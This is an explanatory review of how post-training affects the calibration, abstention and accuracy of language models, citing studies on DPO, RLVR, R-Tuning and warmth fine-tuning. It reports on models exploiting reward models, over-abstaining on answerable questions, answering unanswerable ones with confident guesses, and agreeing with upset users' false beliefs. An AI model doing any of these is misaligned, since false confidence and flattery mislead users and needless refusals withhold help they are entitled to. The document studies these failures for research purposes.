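# Trade-offs between capability and reliability in the post-training of language models

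## Reliability, capability and how to measure a trade-off

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it may follow a question with an answer, a list of further questions, or the rest of an imaginary exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, and all training after pre-training is called post-training. Its aims include making the model useful and making it reliable. Users should be able to depend on a reliable model because it is rarely wrong, its stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, it declines when it has no answer, and it treats the same request consistently over time.

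Whether this kind of reliability reduces capability is disputed, and much of the dispute is about measurement. A model scores lower on most tests if it stops guessing, but also if it has forgotten things. The two cases can look identical on a leaderboard, but developers need to respond to them in opposite ways.

### The stages of post-training

The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate models for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses token by token.

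The next stage is preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred responses and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones, so the team needed no human judges.

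The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. Olmo 3's mathematics checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The intermediate models are public, so other researchers can compare models before and after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does this with 13 of them.

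Reinforcement learning against a learned reward has a well-known failure: training finds responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood after SFT. In the textbook form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

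where the KL divergence is the average, over responses that the current model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the current model assigns to a response and the probability the reference assigns to it. The coefficient β, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "prices movement away from the reference distribution." The best possible solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference and whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1 it ends up about 22,000 times as likely.

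So β already sets a trade-off, since a high value keeps the model close to what it could do before but also limits how far training can correct it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the point that, near the optimum of a penalized objective, making rare bad outputs even rarer must lower the average return somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty from their reinforcement learning, calling this common practice, and reported that it caused no instability or over-optimization. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for long training runs, where it helped to preserve variety in the outputs, and periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one so that the penalty does not come to dominate. According to that paper, arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models that have had no SFT.

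### What reliability consists of

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as several properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools. It divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which here means only that the damage from failures is bounded. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

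Their measures deliberately leave accuracy out. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. People who rely on a model's answers also care how many are wrong, so reliability here has four parts: few wrong answers, calibrated confidence, apt abstention and consistent behavior. Pass@k and pass^k, which count success over several attempts, also measure consistency.

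### One hundred questions

Suppose a model can reliably answer 50 out of 100 questions. It guesses on the other 50 and gets 5 of them right. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 55%, and 45 of its answers are wrong.

Now train this model to abstain, and suppose the training works perfectly, so that the model answers the 50 questions it knows and declines the rest. It gives 50 right answers and no wrong ones. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points although no knowledge has gone anywhere. Two other measures register the improvement. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, has dropped from 100% to 50%, while precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, has climbed from 55% to 100%. (Much of the literature reports selective risk instead, which is 1 minus precision.)

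Training may make a model abstain too often. One such version gives 40 right answers and declines 60 questions, 10 of which it could have answered. In another version, training overwrote some of what the model had learned, so it can answer only 40 questions. It answers those correctly and declines the other 60, so its results are the same as the first version's.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Right when it must answer all 100 |
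|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 55 |
| Perfect abstention | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 55 |
| Over-abstaining | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 55 |
| Damaged | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 46 |

An ordinary report would not distinguish the models in the last two rows, but their scores differ when they can't abstain. The over-abstaining model gives the 10 correct answers it had withheld and guesses another 5 correctly, which brings it back to 55. The damaged model keeps its 40 correct answers and, still guessing right one time in ten, gets 6 of the other 60, for a total of 46.

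A lower score can therefore mean that the model no longer gains points from lucky guesses, declines questions it could answer correctly, or has lost skill. Forced-answer accuracy on the full test detects lost skill, because it matches the original score in the first two cases but falls below it in the third. Forced-answer accuracy on only the declined questions separates the first two cases. With perfect abstention, the model gets 5 of 50 right, which matches the 10% guessing rate in this example. With over-abstention, it gets 15 of 60 right, far more than guessing would produce. This comparison requires an estimate of the guessing rate, which is easy to get for a four-option test (25%) but harder for open questions.

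*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports this second check for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions to be answered from retrieved documents. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, the model was right 10.94% of the time, compared with 53.84% on the questions it had chosen to answer. Most of its abstentions were therefore appropriate, but the average doesn't show whether the 11% it got right were lucky guesses or knowledge it had withheld. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) documents less appropriate abstentions. Models given "Unknown" as an option picked it on answerable questions, and follow-up tests showed that they could produce answers they had said they couldn't give.

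The forced-answer test is limited because it measures only what reaches the output. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training on average made those answers worse. Post-training had the opposite effect when the task was to judge whether negated statements are true. Every model's internal activations contained the right answer, but several base models failed to use it, and post-training corrected this.

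A wrong forced answer is good evidence that a model has lost performance, but weaker evidence that it has lost information. A base model's forced score can also understate the information it contains, which would make later training look more helpful than it was. The distinction matters little to a user, but trouble expressing information may be much easier to fix than missing knowledge. In Laubrock's training study, 2,000 labeled examples were enough to improve the answers on two collections of texts, but reversed them on a third.

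### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety were using the term "alignment tax" before anyone measured one on language models. They used it broadly, for whatever developers give up to make a system behave well. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion forum, includes developer time and extra computing power as well as reduced performance. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano, both early researchers in the field.

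Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested part of this experimentally. At Anthropic they wrote 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, put them before the model's input, and ran the same tests with and without them. On two tests of writing Python functions, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, there was a small loss that did not depend much on size. Formatting details changed the Lambada scores much more than the prompt did, which is a reason to be cautious about small measured losses in general. The result is also narrow, because a prompt doesn't change the weights, and the other method they tried, training a model to behave as if the prompt were present, is mild compared with reinforcement learning. Askell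 and colleagues acknowledged that more intensive interventions might well reduce capability.

Since then the term has mostly meant a difference between two scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it with an equation, as performance on a general test suite before safety training minus performance on the same suite afterward. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes researchers using the term in the same way and cites, among other cases, the regressions found in InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF.

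For the 100 questions, with the always-answering version as the starting point, that equation gives a tax of 5 points for perfect abstention and 15 points for both the over-abstaining version and the damaged one. The developer can fix the over-abstaining version by moving its badly set threshold, but has to teach the damaged version the lost knowledge again. Sun and colleagues study interference between old and new training in the weights, but they list badly calibrated refusals and benchmark sensitivity among the other possible sources of a measured tax.

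### Why one number is not enough

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same zero, so guessing can only help. The obvious fix is to penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions, subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and expresses the result as a percentage of all questions. On this scale the always-answering version gets 10, perfect abstention gets 50, and the over-abstaining and damaged versions get 40 each. This ranks the versions better than accuracy does, but a model that declined every question would score 0, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

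They also report a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get fully right. This rate can fall without any improvement in the model. Deleting 40 of the always-answering version's answers at random leaves, on average, 33 right and 27 wrong answers. The hallucination rate falls from 100% to 40%, while precision stays at 55%.

Any single score has to weigh wrong answers against missing ones, and the ranking of models can depend on that weighting. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the weighting explicit with a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.25, the always-answering version (55 right, 45 wrong) and the over-abstaining one (40 right, none wrong) both score 30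 points. The always-answering version scores higher below that value, and the over-abstaining one scores higher above it. Somebody brainstorming for a pub quiz and somebody checking a drug dose should choose differently between these two models, so no benchmark can set a single τ that suits both people.

The alternative is to report results at every level of caution. This requires a confidence signal from the model, which can be judged in two ways. The first is calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a group's mean confidence and the share of its answers that are right, weighted by group size. If the always-answering version gave 95% confidence for every answer, its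 ECE would be 0.40, because only 55% of its answers are right.

If the model claimed 55% confidence on every answer, its ECE would be 0, but the confidence would be useless for telling the 50 known answers from the 50 guesses. Confidence therefore also needs discrimination, which researchers measure by AUROC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), captures both calibration and discrimination. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. In this example, claiming 55% on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.2475. Claiming 100% on the known questions and 10% on the guesses also gives an ECE of 0, but improves the Brier score to 0.045 (lower is better).

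A confidence signal that separates correct answers from incorrect ones can be used to draw a risk–coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) sets a confidence threshold, counts only the answers above it, records coverage and selective risk, and repeats this for every threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should refuse to classify. A common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

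Such a curve shows that the first three versions in the table are one model at three settings. Every answer is right up to a coverage of 50. Beyond that, each 10 further answers add 1 right and 9 wrong, until 55 are right and 45 wrong. The damaged model's curve matches this one up to a coverage of 40 and then falls below it, with 41 right and 9 wrong at 50. Comparing the two models only at a coverage of 40 would have shown no difference.

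A trade-off can be defined precisely using a Pareto frontier, the set of attainable results in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. Changing the threshold moves a model along its curve, giving up some right answers to get fewer wrong ones. Better training moves the curve, and a model that gives more right answers with no more wrong ones is a Pareto improvement. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a higher curve means higher accuracy at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), or the same accuracy at higher coverage. If two curves cross, neither model is better at every level of coverage. Young derives a theoretical frontier between safety and capability, treating each as a direction in the model's internal space and the KL penalty as a limit on how far training can move the model. If the two directions are at right angles,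 all of the allowed movement can go toward safety without reducing capability. How often real models come near that case is an empirical question.

Even a full risk–coverage curve combines two abilities, answering correctly and telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), and training can improve the first while weakening the second. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that more accurate models also abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training data ends. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measured the two abilities separately before and after reinforcement learning for accuracy. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Discrimination mostly changed little in two Qwen models, but several confidence signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost much of their ability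 to discriminate. The area under the risk–coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 configurations. In the other eight, the model became more accurate but no better at selective answering, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not show.

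## How ordinary post-training makes models confidently wrong

Most post-training rewards correct final answers, responses that people prefer, or a pleasant manner, rather than reliability itself. Pursuing any of these three goals can make a model's mistakes more frequent or more confident.

### Tests that reward guessing

Guessing raised the accuracy score in the example of the hundred questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that guessing raises the expected score under any grading scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When the team asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave a different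 wrong date on each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass the program's tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still get a lower grade than a fair answer with invented details. A developer who uses such scores to choose between two versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect little from additional hallucination tests and want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, with the penalty stated in the question.

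This argument about incentives does not measure how much of any model's guessing they cause. A model learns to maximize its test score only if something in its training pushes it that way. RLVR does so directly, because the reward is often the same grade of 1 or 0, as with Olmo 3's mathematics checker. Whether preference optimization does so depends on whether the judges prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues also credit two post-training methods, RLHF and DPO, with reducing some kinds of errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

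The incentive to guess explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it assigns the guess a high probability. The same paper explains why base models are often well calibrated. Pre-training minimizes the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If a model gave too much probability to everything it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower this loss. The slope of the loss under such a rescaling equals the size of the calibration gap, so the gap is zero where the loss is at a minimum. (This is a weaker property than a low ECE because the gap concerns a single probability threshold.) Reinforcement learning instead maximizes a reward, and a reward of 1 or 0 does not correct excess confidence. Plots that OpenAI published in 2023 show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

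Some departure from a base model's calibration may be unavoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) described post-training as reducing hallucinations while worsening calibration. The 2025 paper extends its result on arbitrary facts: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Answering "I don't know" would avoid those errors but make the model worse at predicting the training text, which has dates in those places. This kind of calibration concerns text prediction, so the argument doesn't rule out a model that abstains on unfamiliar birthdays and reports accurate confidence in the ones it gives.

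### Preference optimization and false confidence

For one pair of responses, the quantity that DPO minimizes is

−log σ(β × margin)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Training pushes the margin up with a force proportional to σ(−β × margin). This σ term is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is 0, and falls to about 0.02 when β × margin reaches 3.8, but it never reaches zero. If judges had ranked the same pair both ways, the opposing forces would balance at some finite margin. Preference datasets usually contain each pair ranked only one way, so training keeps pushing the margin up, however large it gets.

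Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that this pressure produces false confidence. When a training pair concerns a fact the model never learned, training can still widen the margin by concentrating the model's output probabilities. Their mathematical argument covers only the responses in the training pairs, so whether the extra confidence carries over to other questions has to be tested empirically.

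One study compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with the instruction-tuned versions released by their developers. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions, many about obscure people and places. The study measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens of its answer, and counted a wrong answer at 95% or above as a confident error. The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the instruction-tuned models between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10-fold to 35-fold within pairs. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose in every pair. The largest proportional increase was 15.5-fold, from 0.017 to 0.264, in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

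The multiples are so large partly because base models are rarely that confident. Post-training also increased the number of confident right answers, from 2,378 to 4,133 in Mistral-7B. Precision is easier to interpret, and in the base models 96% or 97% of answers with at least 95% confidence were right, compared with 74% to 89% in the instruction-tuned models. That is still a serious loss for anyone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to check.

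Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, but a difference in prompts could account for some or all of the drop. According to the paper's appendix, the base models received an instruction and two worked examples, which show a model what form of answer to give, while the instruction-tuned models received the instruction in chat format and no examples. A separate breakdown in the appendix shows accuracy rising with post-training in every model it lists. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set of questions and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other. These increases and the 8-to-11-point drops cannot come from the same runs, so the paper doesn't establish whether these models lost any factual knowledge.

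Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the changed weights from the effect of the chat format. They gave three instruction-tuned models a bare prompt, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and counted confident errors again.

| Model | Base, two examples | Instruction-tuned, chat format | Instruction-tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
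| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the bare prompt, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The paper concludes that the weights account for most of the increase, but its own counts don't support this, since dropping the chat format removed 49% of the added errors in Mistral, 66% in Qwen and 85% in Llama. The bare prompt also lacked the instruction and examples that the base models had, so the comparison changes several things at once, and the paper reports no accuracy for the bare prompt. The size of the effect is also unstable. Qwen3-8B showed the 35-fold increase in the main comparison but a 10-fold increase here. The claim that post-training increases confident errors seems well supported, but the multiples are not precise.

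A comparison across the training stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama-3.1-8B, is more informative. The average answer was about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length cannot explain the trend. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, as a share of all questions | Precision at 95% confidence |
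|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 96% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 92% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 88% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 87% |

DPO added the most confident errors, which fits the argument about margins. But SFT brought the largest proportional increase, and RLVR, which uses no preference pairs, added another 231 confident errors. So DPO's unlimited margin can explain only part of the increase. SFT also keeps raising the probability of the one response it is imitating, although varied wording in the examples limits this effect, and RLVR concentrates probability on whatever passes the check.

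Huang and colleagues propose to stop rewarding the margin once it is large enough. In the formula above, they cap β × margin, so widening the margin beyond that point no longer changes the loss. The cap is 3.8 where the original model is certain of its next token and falls toward 1.4 as its uncertainty approaches the maximum, so training can add less confidence where the original model had little.

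They tested this by training Mistral-7B-Instruct further on 3,000 preference pairs. After eight passes through the data, the bounded version made 1,559 confident errors, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 made by standard DPO. After one pass, it made 1,591, only 2.4% fewer than standard DPO's 1,630. The model had made 1,615 before any of this training, so the ceiling mostly prevented errors that repeated passes would have added and removed few of the original ones. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 had nearly the same effect over one pass, reducing standard DPO's confident errors to 1,595.

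Still, the ceiling did not reduce capability on the tests reported. Over ten passes, standard DPO lowered factual accuracy from 47.6% to 42.9% and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 61.8%. The version with the ceiling, which also limited false confidence, kept both at their starting levels.

Developers can also adjust a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind the output probabilities by a constant, which spreads the probabilities out without changing the most likely answer, so accuracy stays the same. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, measured an ECE of 11% to 24% in three post-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They used the base model's behavior, rather than labeled answers, to choose a temperature for each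 model, which reduced ECE to between 2% and 5%.

Better calibration does not necessarily make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that 74.6% of the answers Mistral-7B-Instruct gave with at least 95% confidence were right, and that discarding the least confident fifth raised this only to 77.7%. Telling models to say "I do not know" unless they were completely confident worked unevenly. It removed 75% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors but also 35% of its confident right answers, and it removed only 8% of Mistral's confident errors.

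After post-training makes a model more confident, its activations may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After ten passes of standard DPO, simple classifiers applied to the activations of Mistral's middle layers separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, slightly higher than in Huang and colleagues' baseline version. The output probabilities reflected little of this difference.

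### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

RLVR trains models to guess rather than abstain. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0, and a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning compares the reward for each attempt with the expected reward, here 0.3. A right answer is 0.7 above expectation, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" are both 0.3 below it. If every problem in the training set has an answer, abstaining is never rewarded, and training makes it rarer.

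Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the result in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions: 600 word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all the aliens are), and 246 competition problems that a language model had altered and people had checked. In one altered problem, somebody erases one of several consecutive numbers on a blackboard, but the problem does not say where the numbers begin, so it has infinitely many solutions. A model with ordinary RLVR training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

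The models were not good at declining unanswerable questions before training, and training reduced the share they declined for every model on every test set. On the word problems, the share Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%. After training, the share was 9% or lower in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set, and 16% in the other.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward, reversed most of the loss of abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the word problems, 90% of the altered competition problems and 99% of the factual questions. The smallest model barely changed at 10% and needed 30%. Because the two training runs differed only in the share of unanswerable problems, this is good evidence that the choice of problems and rewards causes the loss.

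The repair somewhat lowered accuracy on solvable problems, though most scores changed by 5 points or less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, though that set has only 40 problems. The Llama model's average accuracy was 25% when half the training problems were unanswerable, compared with 36% when none were. The models could also decline solvable problems, so lower scores could reflect declined problems, lost skill or both. Separating the two would require a test that forces the models to answer. The 99% on factual questions is also ambiguous, because all five tests of accuracy were in mathematics or physics. The model may have learned to recognize unanswerable factual questions, or simply to decline factual questions in general.

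*AbstentionBench* found the same tendency across a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets include questions with false premises, missing details, subjective answers and answers that nobody knows. Among the 20 models it tested, fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. Abstention declined even in mathematics and science, the subjects these models were most directly trained on, and using a larger model helped little. Testing finished models isolates the cause less well than a controlled training run, but these results make it less likely that Song and colleagues' finding was specific to their four small models.

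Reasoning models may often recognize that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This account fits how quickly training can restore abstention. When the training mix included enough unanswerable problems, Song and colleagues' two instruction-tuned models often reached their final level of abstention within the first 50 steps. The account may not hold for every model, since in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* discrimination mostly survived reinforcement learning in the Qwen models but not in the Llama model.

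### Warm models and cold ones

Training can also increase errors without rewarding guessing or ranking responses. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' replies in 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, making them warmer but keeping the content. They used SFT to train five models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each trained model with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

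The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but the increase was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

The gap was wider when the user seemed upset or already believed something false. When the message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than that of the original models, compared with 6.8 points higher for the same questions without personal remarks. When the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London, the gap was 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues compare this to human conversation, where people often soften the truth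 to protect a relationship.

General capability changed much less. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed about the same, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would have seen little wrong with four of the five models.

Unchanged benchmark scores do not rule out lost knowledge. MMLU lets a model choose from a list of answers, while trivia questions require it to recall them, and recall could decline first. Two further experiments make lost knowledge unlikely to be the main explanation. In one, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the same conversations and with the same settings, but rewrote the replies in a cold, concise style. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.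 If fine-tuning on these conversations had simply damaged the models, the cold versions should have become less accurate too.

The other experiment involved no training. The researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the original Qwen-32B and Llama-70B to be warm. Errors rose again, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, they rose by as much as 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. The prompt did not change the weights, so it removed none of the knowledge stored in them.

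## Fine-tuning data matched to what the model knows

Ordinary SFT gives the model an answer to imitate for every question, including questions it can't answer. Developers can use "I don't know" as the training response instead, but which questions should get it depends on what the model knows. For example, a model asked for the capital of the Toledo District in Belize should learn to reply "Punta Gorda" if it knows the answer and to decline otherwise. Developers therefore test the model first and write the training examples to fit the results.

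### From sampled answers to labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, set out the usual steps. For each open question, they sampled ten answers from the untuned model and estimated its success rate as the share that matched the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the correct option. They kept the reference answer if the estimated success rate was at or above a threshold and replaced it with "I don't know" otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on the mixture in the ordinary way.

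The threshold works like τ in the scoring rule described earlier. Sampling several answers to each question makes the labels less random. If the threshold is 50% and the model gets a question right 30% of the time, its label should be "I don't know". Labeling it from one sample would wrongly mark it as known 30% of the time, compared with 15% for ten samples.

### What new facts do to old ones

Training a model on answers it doesn't know may also make it worse at giving the ones it does know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt took the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as Unknown, which happened with 36% of the questions. They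 classed the rest as HighlyKnown if the most probable answer was right with every prompt, MaybeKnown if it was right with only some, and WeaklyKnown if only sampled answers were ever right.

They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size and tested the model on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. When the team stopped training at the point of best performance on separate development questions, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. With longer training, test accuracy followed a simple pattern:

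accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions right at the early stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. The model had to answer every question, so the drop cannot be due to withheld answers.

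Training on facts the model only half knew (MaybeKnown) gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on the facts it knew best (HighlyKnown). The gain came mainly from better accuracy on other half-known facts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak when half the training facts were unknown, but stayed stable when all of them were known.

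Gekhman and colleagues thought that the model was probably learning a habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge, but newer work by Kaplan and colleagues points to interference between similar facts. Any unfamiliar fact should encourage such a habit, so they trained models on different kinds of invented facts. Facts about entities with realistic names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, while even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. A KL penalty, with a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model as the reference, reduced the loss of factual accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. Developers therefore don't have to remove every unknown fact to protect the old ones. The damage was also smaller on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, where standard SFT lowered factual accuracy by 2.6 points.

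### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had already used a test of the model's knowledge to teach it to express doubt. The untuned model was asked each training question once. The main version of the method keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" if the model answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it didn't. This version still trains on unknown facts, but for only one pass, which should do little harm if Gekhman and colleagues' results apply here.

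A second version replaces the answers to questions the model got wrong with phrases such as "It is impossible to know". Later papers often use the name R-Tuning for this version, as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does. The table shows this version's results with LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, converted to percentages of all questions.

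| LLaMA-13B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.5 | 58.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5 | 33.5 | 0 |
| R-Tuning, second version | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |

The R-Tuning model gave almost no wrong answers, but it also gave far fewer right ones than the ordinarily fine-tuned model. The ordinarily fine-tuned model must have correctly answered at least 40% of the questions that the R-Tuning model declined, even if it got all the others right. Some of those correct answers may have been educated guesses, since the training and test questions cover the same kinds of fact and a model can learn which answers are common. For questions about kinds of fact absent from training, the minimum is 17%.

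Smaller models sometimes declined almost every question. LLaMA-7B answered only 9.6% of the questions in a test drawn from MMLU and got fewer than half of those right.

### Labels that go stale

The R-Tuning model answered 44% of the ParaRel questions, close to the 41.5% that the untuned model could answer correctly and well below the 66.5% that ordinary fine-tuning reached. The labels record what the model could do before training, but training changes what it can do. Outdated labels would lead to a result like this.

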